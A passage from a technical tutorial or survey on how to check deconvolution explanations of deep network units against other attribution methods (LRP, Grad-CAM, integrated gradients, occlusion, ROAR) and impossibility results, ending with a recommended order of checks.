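As long as the inputs aren't negative, the two terms containing $x_2$ cancel and the output is simply $x_1$. At (2, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is correct. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal at the second hidden unit and returns (1, 1). Deconvolution also returns (1, 1), because both hidden units are active and the two methods differ only at inactive ones. A careless reader would conclude from their agreement that $x_2$ affects the output.

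Disagreement between deconvolution and guided backpropagation is more useful than agreement, because it comes only from silent units, as in the four-unit network. Comparing the two can therefore show how much of a deconvolution picture came through silent units, but not whether the rest is right.

The same caution applies to *Guided Grad-CAM*, which multiplies a coarse Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation picture. A short paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), reports that the combination helped untrained people pick the better of two networks even when both made the same predictions. Grad-CAM can make the highlighted regions depend on the class, but all the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the combination therefore also loses negative signals.

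Deconvolution-based explanations can still be useful. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, methods of this kind have helped detect spurious correlations that a network had learned. They can suggest hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses requires another method.

### Which LRP rules share the defect

LRP starts with the activation it is explaining and divides that number among the units one layer down, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If $a_i$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ above, the lower unit contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$. The plainest rule, LRP-0 (also called LRP-z), divides the relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

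$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) follows a principle that Anders and colleagues describe as conservation. Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the pixel scores add up to the activation being explained. A unit with zero activation contributes nothing, so under LRP it receives no relevance. LRP therefore avoids deconvolution's main fault without using the ReLU mask, and it needs only one backward pass.

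In the four-unit network, LRP-0 gives the hidden units 2, −1, 0 and 0, and the inputs (2, −1). This matches the gradient multiplied by the input because the two methods are equivalent in ReLU networks without biases. Using both therefore provides only one check.

LRP-0 becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the rule passes down 50 and −49. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to prevent this. If that number is also 0.1, the unit passes down 25 and −24.5. These values are smaller, but they sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

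Other rules avoid the instability by treating positive and negative contributions separately. The general form, in the notation of Sixt and colleagues, is

$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}-\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right)R_j, \qquad \alpha-\beta=1.$$

(Zang and colleagues put a plus sign in the middle and require $\alpha+\beta=1$, so their β has the opposite sign. Anyone copying settings from a paper should check which version it uses.)

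With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. This is the z⁺ rule, which the related methods excitation backpropagation and deep Taylor decomposition also use. In the network $g$ above, where $x_2$ cancels out, the first hidden unit contributes 3 to the output and the second contributes −1. The z⁺ rule assigns the entire output of 2 to the first hidden unit and splits it two to one between the inputs, for scores of (4/3, 2/3). Like deconvolution, it credits $x_2$ because it discards the negative contribution that would have cancelled the positive one.

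Sixt and colleagues proved that chains of non-negative steps lose their dependence on where the signal started. They also tested rules that keep some negative relevance. The next table summarises their findings for LRP.

| Rule | Negative contributions | Does the picture lose its dependence on the top layers? |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Kept | No |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Dropped | Yes |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Kept at half weight | Yes |
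| α = 5, β = 4 | Kept at almost full weight | Less on VGG-16, but considerably on ResNet-50 |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, an αβ rule in convolutional ones | Kept at the top, reduced or dropped below | Partly on VGG-16, yes on ResNet-50 |

For the mixed rule in the last row, Sixt and colleagues found that the top layers of VGG-16 could only make whole regions of the picture stronger or weaker, and had no effect on which details appeared within a region. This is enough to change the pictures when someone randomises those layers, so the rule seems to pass the randomisation test. Another remedy, *contrastive LRP*, subtracts a picture for all the other classes from the picture for the chosen one. This increases the difference between classes but does not change the underlying convergence.

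LRP-γ, which several libraries offer, adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight. Sixt and colleagues don't cover it in this comparison, but it follows from the formula that, when the activations aren't negative, the rule equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. Large values of γ should therefore cause the same defect as the z⁺ rule.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* is therefore misleading when it lists LRP as passing the weight randomisation test without distinguishing between rules. Anders and colleagues complain instead that many libraries offer only LRP-0 or LRP-ε, although neither is universally recommended. Their software lets users assign a different rule to each layer, which is reasonable for producing readable pictures. The noisier plain rule is a better check on deconvolution, however, because readability often comes from suppressing the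 negative contributions that the check is supposed to restore.

Negative contributions are often informative, and someone who sees only positive scores will miss them. In radar images of military vehicles, Zang and colleagues found cases where one part of a vehicle counted for the predicted class and another counted against it. They suggest that a distinctive part, such as the barrel of a self-propelled gun, supports the classification, while wheels, which many vehicles have, count against it.

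### Grad-CAM can check the place but not the detail

Grad-CAM doesn't send anything back to the pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduces it as a way to find the regions that matter for any chosen target, such as the score for "dog". The program picks a convolutional layer with feature maps $A^k$, each with $M$ positions, and computes the gradient of the target $f$ at every position. The average gradient over a map becomes that map's weight:

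$$w_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p=\max\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k_p,\;0\Big).$$

The result $L$ has one value per position, and the program enlarges it to the size of the image. Researchers usually choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial information (*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, 2021). In VGG-16, this layer gives a map of 14 by 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. Computing the map takes only one forward pass and a short backward pass.

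If we treat the hidden units of the four-unit network as four feature maps with one position each, Grad-CAM returns the single number 2 − 1 = 1, which gives no information about the two inputs. In an image, Grad-CAM can similarly show that a deconvolution highlights the right region, but not that the eyes or whiskers drawn there are real.

A silent position has zero activation, so it adds nothing to the map directly, but its gradient still counts towards the average that weights the active positions. Suppose a layer has a single feature map with two positions, whose activations are 4 and 0 and whose gradients are 1 and −3. The average gradient is −1, so the active position gets −4, which the final ReLU turns into zero. Yet this position supports the target, since its own gradient times its activation is 4. In a layer where 93% of units are silent, most positions in that average may be silent.

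A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which would give 4 and 0 here. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the relative fall in the score as that map's weight, so it needs no gradients but does need an extra run for each map.

### Explaining the same activation

Rahman and colleagues warn that explanation methods have different goals and assumptions, so one can rarely replace another directly. A common mistake is to deconvolve a unit in layer 5 and then try to confirm the picture with an occlusion map for the predicted class. The unit and the class can depend on different parts of the photograph, so we would learn little about the deconvolution from whether the two results agree.

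Most of the methods can explain an internal unit if its activation $a_u(x)$ replaces the network's output $f(x)$. Occlusion and Shapley values then use the value of $a_u$ recorded in each forward run. Integrated gradients differentiates $a_u$, and its scores should add up to $a_u(x)-a_u(x')$. DeepLIFT and LRP start their backward pass at the unit, and Shrikumar and colleagues define DeepLIFT for any target neuron.

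Grad-CAM is awkward to use as a check on deconvolution because it can highlight positions that have no connection to the unit being explained. It can explain a unit only in terms of a layer below it, and it applies one weight to each entire feature map in that layer. But a unit with a 3 by 3 filter depends on just nine positions in the layer directly beneath. HiResCAM avoids this problem because it weights each position by its own gradient, which is zero wherever the unit has no connection.

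Software libraries also offer *conductance*, whose name appears near the options for explaining a layer. It answers the opposite question. Instead of explaining what drove a unit, it measures how much of the change in the output went through that unit:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_u=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_u}\,\frac{d a_u}{dt}\,dt,$$

where $t$ runs along the path from the baseline to the input. In the four-unit network with a zero baseline, the hidden units have conductances of 2, −1, 0 and 0, which add up to the output. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derives a similar extension of integrated gradients to intermediate layers. Conductance is a good way to decide which unit deserves a deconvolution, but it can't check the picture that results.

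Two smaller differences can spoil a comparison. The first is whether each method explains a class score or the probability that softmax computes from all the scores. Covering a cat in the background can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the score for "dog", because it lowers the score for "cat". Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1, whereas a deconvolution usually starts from a score, so it is best to use the score for both. The second difference, for an internal unit, is whether each method explains its value before or after the ReLU. If the unit is inactive, its activation stays at zero under most small changes, but the sum before the ReLU still shows what is keeping it below zero.

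### Transformers

In a transformer, each position, such as a word or an image patch, takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Deconvolution has no rule for this operation, called *attention*. Occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients still work, because they need only outputs or ordinary gradients. For text, occlusion removes or replaces words instead of covering pixels. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that represents each word as a list of zeros.

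*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites evidence that quite different attention weights can lead to almost the same prediction. This counts against using the weights as an explanation, although they resemble one because they are positive and add up to one. The paper instead names two methods that have become standard for transformers, but its literature search ended in April 2025, so it may miss more recent variants.

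*Attention rollout* combines the weights of all the layers. If $A^{(l)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each position's own information past the attention step, then rollout computes

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\tfrac12\big(A^{(l)}+I\big).$$

Rollout uses only attention weights and leaves out the feed-forward blocks. It also includes no class score or unit, so its result is the same for every class. Because every matrix in the product is non-negative, the product can converge in the way Sixt and colleagues proved for the z⁺ rule. Suppose there are two positions, and in every layer each puts 60% of its attention on itself and 40% on the other. After one layer, rollout traces 80% of a position's information to itself. After 12 layers, it traces only 50.1% to itself, so the two positions have practically the same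 explanation. Real attention varies between layers, so convergence may be slower, but rollout is still a poor check on whether a picture belongs to a particular unit.

The other standard method is a version of LRP that passes the class score back through the attention and feed-forward blocks. Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies a weight $p$ by a value $v$, and both depend on the input. If $p$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 4, the product is 2. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits $p$ and $v$ with 2 each, which doubles the total relevance to 4. A rule that conserves relevance could treat $p$ as a constant and give all 2 to $v$, or divide the 2 between them. Treating $p$ as a constant is simpler, but it leaves out the inputs that made the network attend to that position.

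According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the transformer version of LRP conserves relevance in each layer. This keeps the total correct but doesn't guarantee that relevance is divided correctly among the words. LRP also works with smooth activation functions such as GELU. Under LRP-0, a unit with an activation close to zero makes a correspondingly small contribution, so there is no need to choose a threshold below which a unit counts as inactive. DeepLIFT calls for more caution because its close relationship to integrated gradients doesn't hold in networks with attention.

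### The methods compared

| Method | Information taken from the forward pass | Dependence on a baseline | Resolution | Defects shared with deconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs for altered inputs | Yes, the filling of the patch | Size of the patch | None |
| Shapley values by sampling | Outputs for many combinations of inputs | Yes | Usually groups of pixels | None |
| Integrated gradients | ReLU masks and pooling switches at every step of the path | Yes | Pixel | Detail partly follows the switches |
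| DeepLIFT | Activations for the input and the reference | Yes | Pixel | Detail partly follows the pooling layers |
| LRP-0 | Activations | Implicitly zero | Pixel | Detail partly follows the pooling layers |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | Activations | No explicit baseline | Pixel | Drops negative contributions; depends little on the top layers |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of one layer, and the masks and switches above it | No | One cell of the feature map | Drops negative totals, but only in the final map |
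| Guided backpropagation | ReLU masks and pooling switches | No | Pixel | Backward ReLU; detail follows the switches; low neuron selectivity |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | No | One word or image patch | Does not depend on the chosen unit or class |

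## What does agreement between methods prove?

Agreement between two methods supports an explanation only if one of them could have been wrong without the other. If they share the step that causes an error, they will produce the same wrong explanation. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because two correct methods can give different results when they measure different things.

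A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether the methods' errors are independent. Suppose a deconvolution and the method we check it with each highlight the right region of an image 70% of the time. When either is wrong, it highlights one of ten other regions at random. In the middle row of the table, both methods highlight the same wrong region in 20% of images, perhaps because both redraw the most prominent object. Their remaining errors are independent.

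| How the errors are related | How often the methods agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 98% |
| Same error in 20% of images | 81% | 75% |
| Always the same | 100% | 70% |

Methods agree most often when they compute their explanations in the same way, but then their agreement is no evidence that the explanations are correct. Guided backpropagation shares the backward ReLU and the switches with deconvolution, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. Agreement between deconvolution and occlusion is stronger evidence because occlusion uses neither.

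### How often do methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

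Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered inputs. They didn't include deconvolution.

Some of their measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. One dataset describes criminal defendants by seven features, and one measure is the share of the top five features that two methods have in common. Any two sets of five features chosen from seven must share at least three, so this measure can't fall below 60%, and random rankings would average 71%. The results for text are clearer. For a network that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

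For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored features explains the difference. But LIME and KernelSHAP also work in much the same way, by removing regions and fitting a linear model to the outputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same correlation between unrelated methods would be.

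The results for the defendants show a similar pattern. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. The two pairs measure different things. For the function $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 10), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks the first feature higher. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (3, 10), which ranks the second feature higher. Both rankings are correct, because the first feature has more effect per unit of change and the second contributed more to the output.

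Krishna and colleagues propose that disagreement may increase with model complexity because methods then produce "differently false explanations". That may be part of the reason, but the example shows that two methods can disagree about a model with no complexity, even when neither explanation is false.

They also asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations. The most common reasons for a choice were that one method seemed inherently better, for example because it was newer or had better theory behind it (33%), and that one explanation matched intuition (32%). The paper's headline figure is that in 86% of responses, people used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve a conflict, but this comes from only 14 people. Two of the 14 proposed measuring which explanation was more accurate.

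Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a training method that lets them control how much explanation methods disagree. This might produce a simpler network on which different methods rightly converge. But once a network has been trained for agreement, agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

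### Comparing methods at the same layer

Some apparent differences between methods arise because they are applied at different layers. Grad-CAM usually has to explain only the few operations above the last convolutional layer, whereas integrated gradients usually explain the whole network, starting from the pixels.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele compared methods at the same layers in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and asked each method to explain one of the classes. They scored each method by the share of its positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph. A map that marked everything equally would score 25%.

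At the pixels, integrated gradients and gradient times input did little better than that. At the last convolutional layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did poorly at earlier layers. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came largely from the choice of layer. Rao and colleagues write that differences between some methods "essentially vanish" when the methods are compared at the same layer. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), says more cautiously that the gap narrows considerably.

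For some networks, simple algebra explains why the methods agree. In a ResNet, the network averages each of the last feature maps over its $M$ positions and then takes a weighted sum. If $A^k_p$ is the activation of map $k$ at position $p$ and $v_k$ is the weight of that map, the class score is

$$f=\sum_k v_k\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_p A^k_p .$$

Gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and Grad-CAM before its final ReLU all give position $p$ the same score, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_k v_kA^k_p$. Because they calculate the same quantity, their agreement counts as one result rather than three.

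The gradient alone is $v_k/M$ at every position, so it can't be used to distinguish positions. Rao and colleagues found that the gradient and guided backpropagation had constant scores at this layer in most of their networks. They didn't test deconvolution, but it would have the same problem there, because no ReLU lies between the layer and the class score.

Matching the layers didn't remove every difference. LRP did well at all depths when it used a rule that passes back only positive contributions in most convolutional layers. When Rao and colleagues gave negative contributions nearly equal weight, LRP did poorly at the pixels. This is probably because the positive rule keeps the signs from the top of the network down to the pixels. If the map is in the right place at the top, it stays there, even though the method ignores much of what the lower layers compute. A method can therefore score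 well on localisation because of the same kind of omission that makes deconvolution unreliable.

Blurring also made methods more alike. When Rao and colleagues smoothed VGG19's pixel-level integrated-gradients maps, the maps located the right photograph much better. The rank correlation between the maps' localisation scores and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.3 to 0.78. Some disagreement between pixel maps is therefore noise that averages out over a region, so it makes sense to compare maps before and after blurring. But agreement between blurred maps can't confirm the fine detail in a deconvolution, because blurring removes that detail.

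### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

Testing an explanation against the network is better than comparing it with another explanation. In a *deletion* test, we remove pixels in order of their importance in the explanation, highest first, and record how quickly the activation falls. In an *insertion* test, we start with a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order. If the explanation is good, the activation should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second.

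The main flaw in removing pixels is that the removed pixels can still affect the network. Rao and colleagues point out that a patch set to zero has a shape and a location, and that the network may respond to both. Removing thousands of scattered pixels also creates a speckled image unlike anything in the training data, so the activation may drop sharply no matter which pixels we remove.

Using a second fill and another unit's picture, the controls suggested earlier for occlusion and reactivation, addresses much of this objection. Removing the same number of pixels according to the other unit's picture creates similar speckles, so the difference between the two results is more informative than the fall alone. Like occlusion, though, the test can still miss parts of the image that can substitute for each other.

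Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, *Remove and Retrain* (ROAR). As Krishna and colleagues describe it, ROAR retrains the model with and without the features an explanation ranks highest. Because the model has then been trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels held useful information.

But retraining means the test measures a different network from the one being explained. Suppose every photograph of a horse has the same watermark in two corners, and the original network uses only the left one. A correct explanation marks the left watermark. If we remove it and retrain, the new network can learn to use the right one and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. The removal can also reveal the class, because cutting out a horse leaves a horse-shaped hole.

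ROAR measures how much information the marked pixels hold about the labels, and a large fall in accuracy shows that the remaining pixels can't replace that information. This is useful to know, but a deconvolution isn't supposed to explain it. ROAR is even less suitable for an internal unit, since the unit in the same position in a retrained network may detect something else. Krishna and colleagues also object that people often have to explain models they can't retrain.

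### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating data in which they know the relevant features. For example, they can paste a square into half of the images and train a network to detect it. A correct explanation should then mark the square.

This works only if the network uses the square. It might instead use a faint edge that the pasting left behind, in which case an accurate explanation would look wrong. We can reduce this risk by checking that the output changes when we move or remove the square. Pasted squares are also much simpler than real images, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on real ones.

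Rao and colleagues control the network as well as the data. In a test called DiFull, they process four photographs separately and give each its own classifier, which has no connection to the other three photographs. Any attribution of that classifier's score to those three must be wrong. When they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could have affected the score.

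The gradient-based methods were almost perfect in this test, but for a trivial reason. A missing connection has a weight of zero, so no signal can travel back through it. Deconvolution would also pass, even if it drew the wrong details in the right photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't judge attributions inside the correct photograph, and they call passing it a necessary but not sufficient condition.

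A test can also share an error with the methods it evaluates. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose one pixel contains a lesion signal plus the lighting, and a second contains only the lighting. A network can detect the lesion by subtracting the second pixel from the first. If the lesion signal is 3 and the lighting is 2, the pixels are 5 and 2, and the output is 3.

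The gradient is (1, −1), so it gives the second pixel as much weight as the first. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also credit the second pixel, with scores of (5, −2). A deletion test seems to confirm that this pixel matters, because setting it to zero changes the output from 3 to 5. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LRP, Shapley values and LIME as methods that also credit suppressors, along with pixel flipping, a form of deletion test. Deconvolution isn't on the list, but it would return the gradient here because this small network has no ReLUs.

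The network uses the second pixel, so an explanation of the network should include it. But a doctor reading the map could easily conclude, wrongly, that the pixel shows signs of a lesion. Agreement among all the methods and the test would not make that conclusion any more likely.

Recent evaluations don't provide much direct evidence about deconvolution in deep layers. Deconvolution did poorly on the brain-lesion benchmark in the 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, but that benchmark and *Feature salience* (2026) both concern explanations of a network's output. Neither shows whether a picture of a chosen deep unit is correct.

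### Maps that follow blood vessels

Deconvolution did much better, at least by eye, in a comparison of brain-scan explanations. In *TorchEsegeta*, Chatterjee, Das and colleagues (2021) examined three networks that mark blood vessels in three-dimensional magnetic resonance scans. They judged Captum's deconvolution, Captum's gradient saliency and another library's plain backpropagation more interpretable than the other methods because their maps mainly followed the vessels, though gradient saliency also marked some surrounding tissue.

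de Vries, Zwezerijnen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine*, repeat this result in a review of 75 studies. They add that other methods, with DeepLIFT as one example, also highlighted areas outside the vessels. But Chatterjee and colleagues' complaint about DeepLIFT was that it missed large parts of the vessels.

The result is weak evidence that the maps are correct. These scans are designed to make blood vessels stand out, and the networks are meant to mark them, so the input, the desired output and a plausible explanation all look alike. A program that copied the bright lines from the scan without using the network would produce a map that followed the vessels closely. Deconvolution may do something similar, since Nie and colleagues found that it can partly reconstruct the input image when the network has max pooling.

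To test this, someone could add a bright line to a part of a scan that has no vessel. If the deconvolution marks the line but removing the line doesn't change the network's vessel score, the deconvolution reproduces the scan. The comparison should also include a copy of the scan as one of the maps. If people rate the copy as highly as the deconvolution, their ratings can't show that the deconvolution explains the network.

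The comparison also shows that two libraries, Captum and TorchRay, can produce different maps using supposedly the same method. Captum's deconvolution mostly followed the vessels, while TorchRay's concentrated on certain parts of the brain. TorchRay's gradient map missed large parts of the vessels, unlike Captum's. One possible confound is that one of the three networks uses leaky ReLUs, to which Captum may not apply its deconvolution rule.

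Chatterjee and colleagues also calculated *infidelity*, which measures how badly an explanation $\phi$ predicts the effect of a change $I$ to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\big].$$

Lower infidelity is better, and guided backpropagation had the lowest on all three networks. Deconvolution beat gradient saliency on two of them. But every score was below $2\times10^{-15}$. If the changes to the input hardly affected the output, a blank map with $\phi=0$ would also have scored close to zero. Without a blank map's score, we can't tell whether any of these explanations predicted how the output changed.

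Chatterjee and colleagues write that only experts such as clinicians can carry out the real evaluation, which they left for later. A clinician could judge whether a map would be useful, but couldn't work out which pixels the network used just from knowing where the vessels are.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists comparison with human explanations as a common error in evaluation. One example is the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a review. Researchers favoured a method that marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, because a person would read the phrase that way. But that explanation would be wrong if the network had ignored "used to be".

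### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some disagreements can't be settled by finding a better score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that satisfy completeness and are *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Here, a method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

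The theorem concerns using only the scores to infer how the output would respond if one feature changed within a certain range, such as whether raising the feature would raise the output. No rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing if the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as those that ReLU networks can represent, and the baseline extends outside the range.

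An example with one feature shows why. Compare

$$f(x)=x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=3\max(x,0)-4\max(x-0.5,\,0).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ equal 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 increases $f$ and decreases $g$. The score correctly describes the total change from the baseline, but that isn't enough to predict the effect of a further change in $x$.

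Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple functions $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, because one could object that the theorem is about the worst case. Under their conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the slope at $x=1$ between 25% and 50% of the time.

In experiments on three image datasets, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, and so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. However, these experiments changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range, so they are weak evidence about whether a map can find an important *region*. They didn't include deconvolution, and the theorem doesn't cover deconvolution because its scores aren't complete. This is no reason to trust deconvolution more, since the theorem doesn't show that methods outside its scope do better.

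Bilodeau and colleagues leave several things possible. Attribution methods can describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient correctly describes a small enough change. Anyone who can run the model can also make the change of interest and see what happens. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

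$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give 92%. If $L$ is 100, which allows much more abrupt changes, it takes about 575 trials to reach 90%. The number of trials also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. Testing a few specific changes is therefore more practical than searching for every possible effect.

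*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two equally accurate models that each rely on a different one of two nearly identical features. A ranking of the features that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one model or leave the two features unranked. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete in this case. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so the problem could easily arise in images.

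*Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, found an average correlation of 0.52 between attribution maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point. It cites the principle that functionally equivalent models should have similar attributions. That principle may not apply to these networks, because two networks with similarly high accuracy can still respond differently to many inputs. Low agreement is a good reason not to treat a map as a discovery about the heart, but each map could still describe its own network accurately.

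### An order of checks

For a deconvolution of a deep layer, it makes sense to start with the cheap checks that can rule the picture out:

1. Test the software on the network with four hidden units used earlier, where deconvolution should give (−1, 1) at the input (2, 1). Then confirm that the program has found every ReLU in the real network and that the chosen unit is active.
2. Keep the photograph and choose another unit at the same position. Compare both pictures with each other and with a plain edge drawing of the photograph. If all three are nearly the same, stop, unless occlusion shows that both units really depend on the same details.
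3. Measure the share of the signal that passes through silent units in each layer. A high share doesn't prove that the picture is wrong, but it makes the next check more important.
4. Cover parts of the photograph and record the unit's activation, using at least two kinds of fill. The picture should predict this unit's results better than another unit's picture does.
5. Compute integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for the same unit and compare the signs and the main regions. This can reveal negative contributions that the deconvolution dropped.
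6. Turn the picture into a prediction and test it. If it seems to show that the unit responds to a dog's eyes, edit out the eyes in new photographs, and edit the ears as a control. Write down the expected result before running the network.
7. If the claim is about the network's decision, remove the unit and see whether the output changes.

When the checks conflict, the direct tests should usually count for more than another backward picture. But they answer only the question that the particular change asks, and some conflicts need a further test:

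| Conflict | Possible reason | What to do and report |
|---|---|---|
| The picture marks a region, but covering it has no effect | Redrawing, silent units, or another region that can take its place | Cover the likely substitutes together; if there is still no effect, report the region as unsupported |
| Covering a region lowers the activation, but the picture leaves it blank | The backward ReLU dropped the signal, or the region kept an inhibiting unit silent | Report that the region matters and that the picture is incomplete |
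| The gradient and integrated gradients rank regions differently | One describes a small change, the other a contribution since the baseline | Report both, with the question each one answers |
| Two kinds of fill give different results | The network responds to the fill | Report both results and make no claim that depends on one fill |
| Two deconvolution programs differ | They treat ReLUs, pooling or the starting signal differently | Find the difference before interpreting either picture |

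Averaging two conflicting maps is a poor solution because the average may not measure what either map measures. Picking the check that agrees best with a map is worse. If five independent checks each have a 20% chance of agreeing with a wrong map, the chance that at least one agrees is 67%.

A report should therefore list every check, including those that failed, and state the unit, layer, software, baseline and fill. It should also say how many units and photographs the researchers examined. Rao and colleagues sort maps from best to worst and show examples from across the range, since a method can do well on half the images and badly on the rest. A report on deconvolution should likewise show the median and worst pictures beside the best one.
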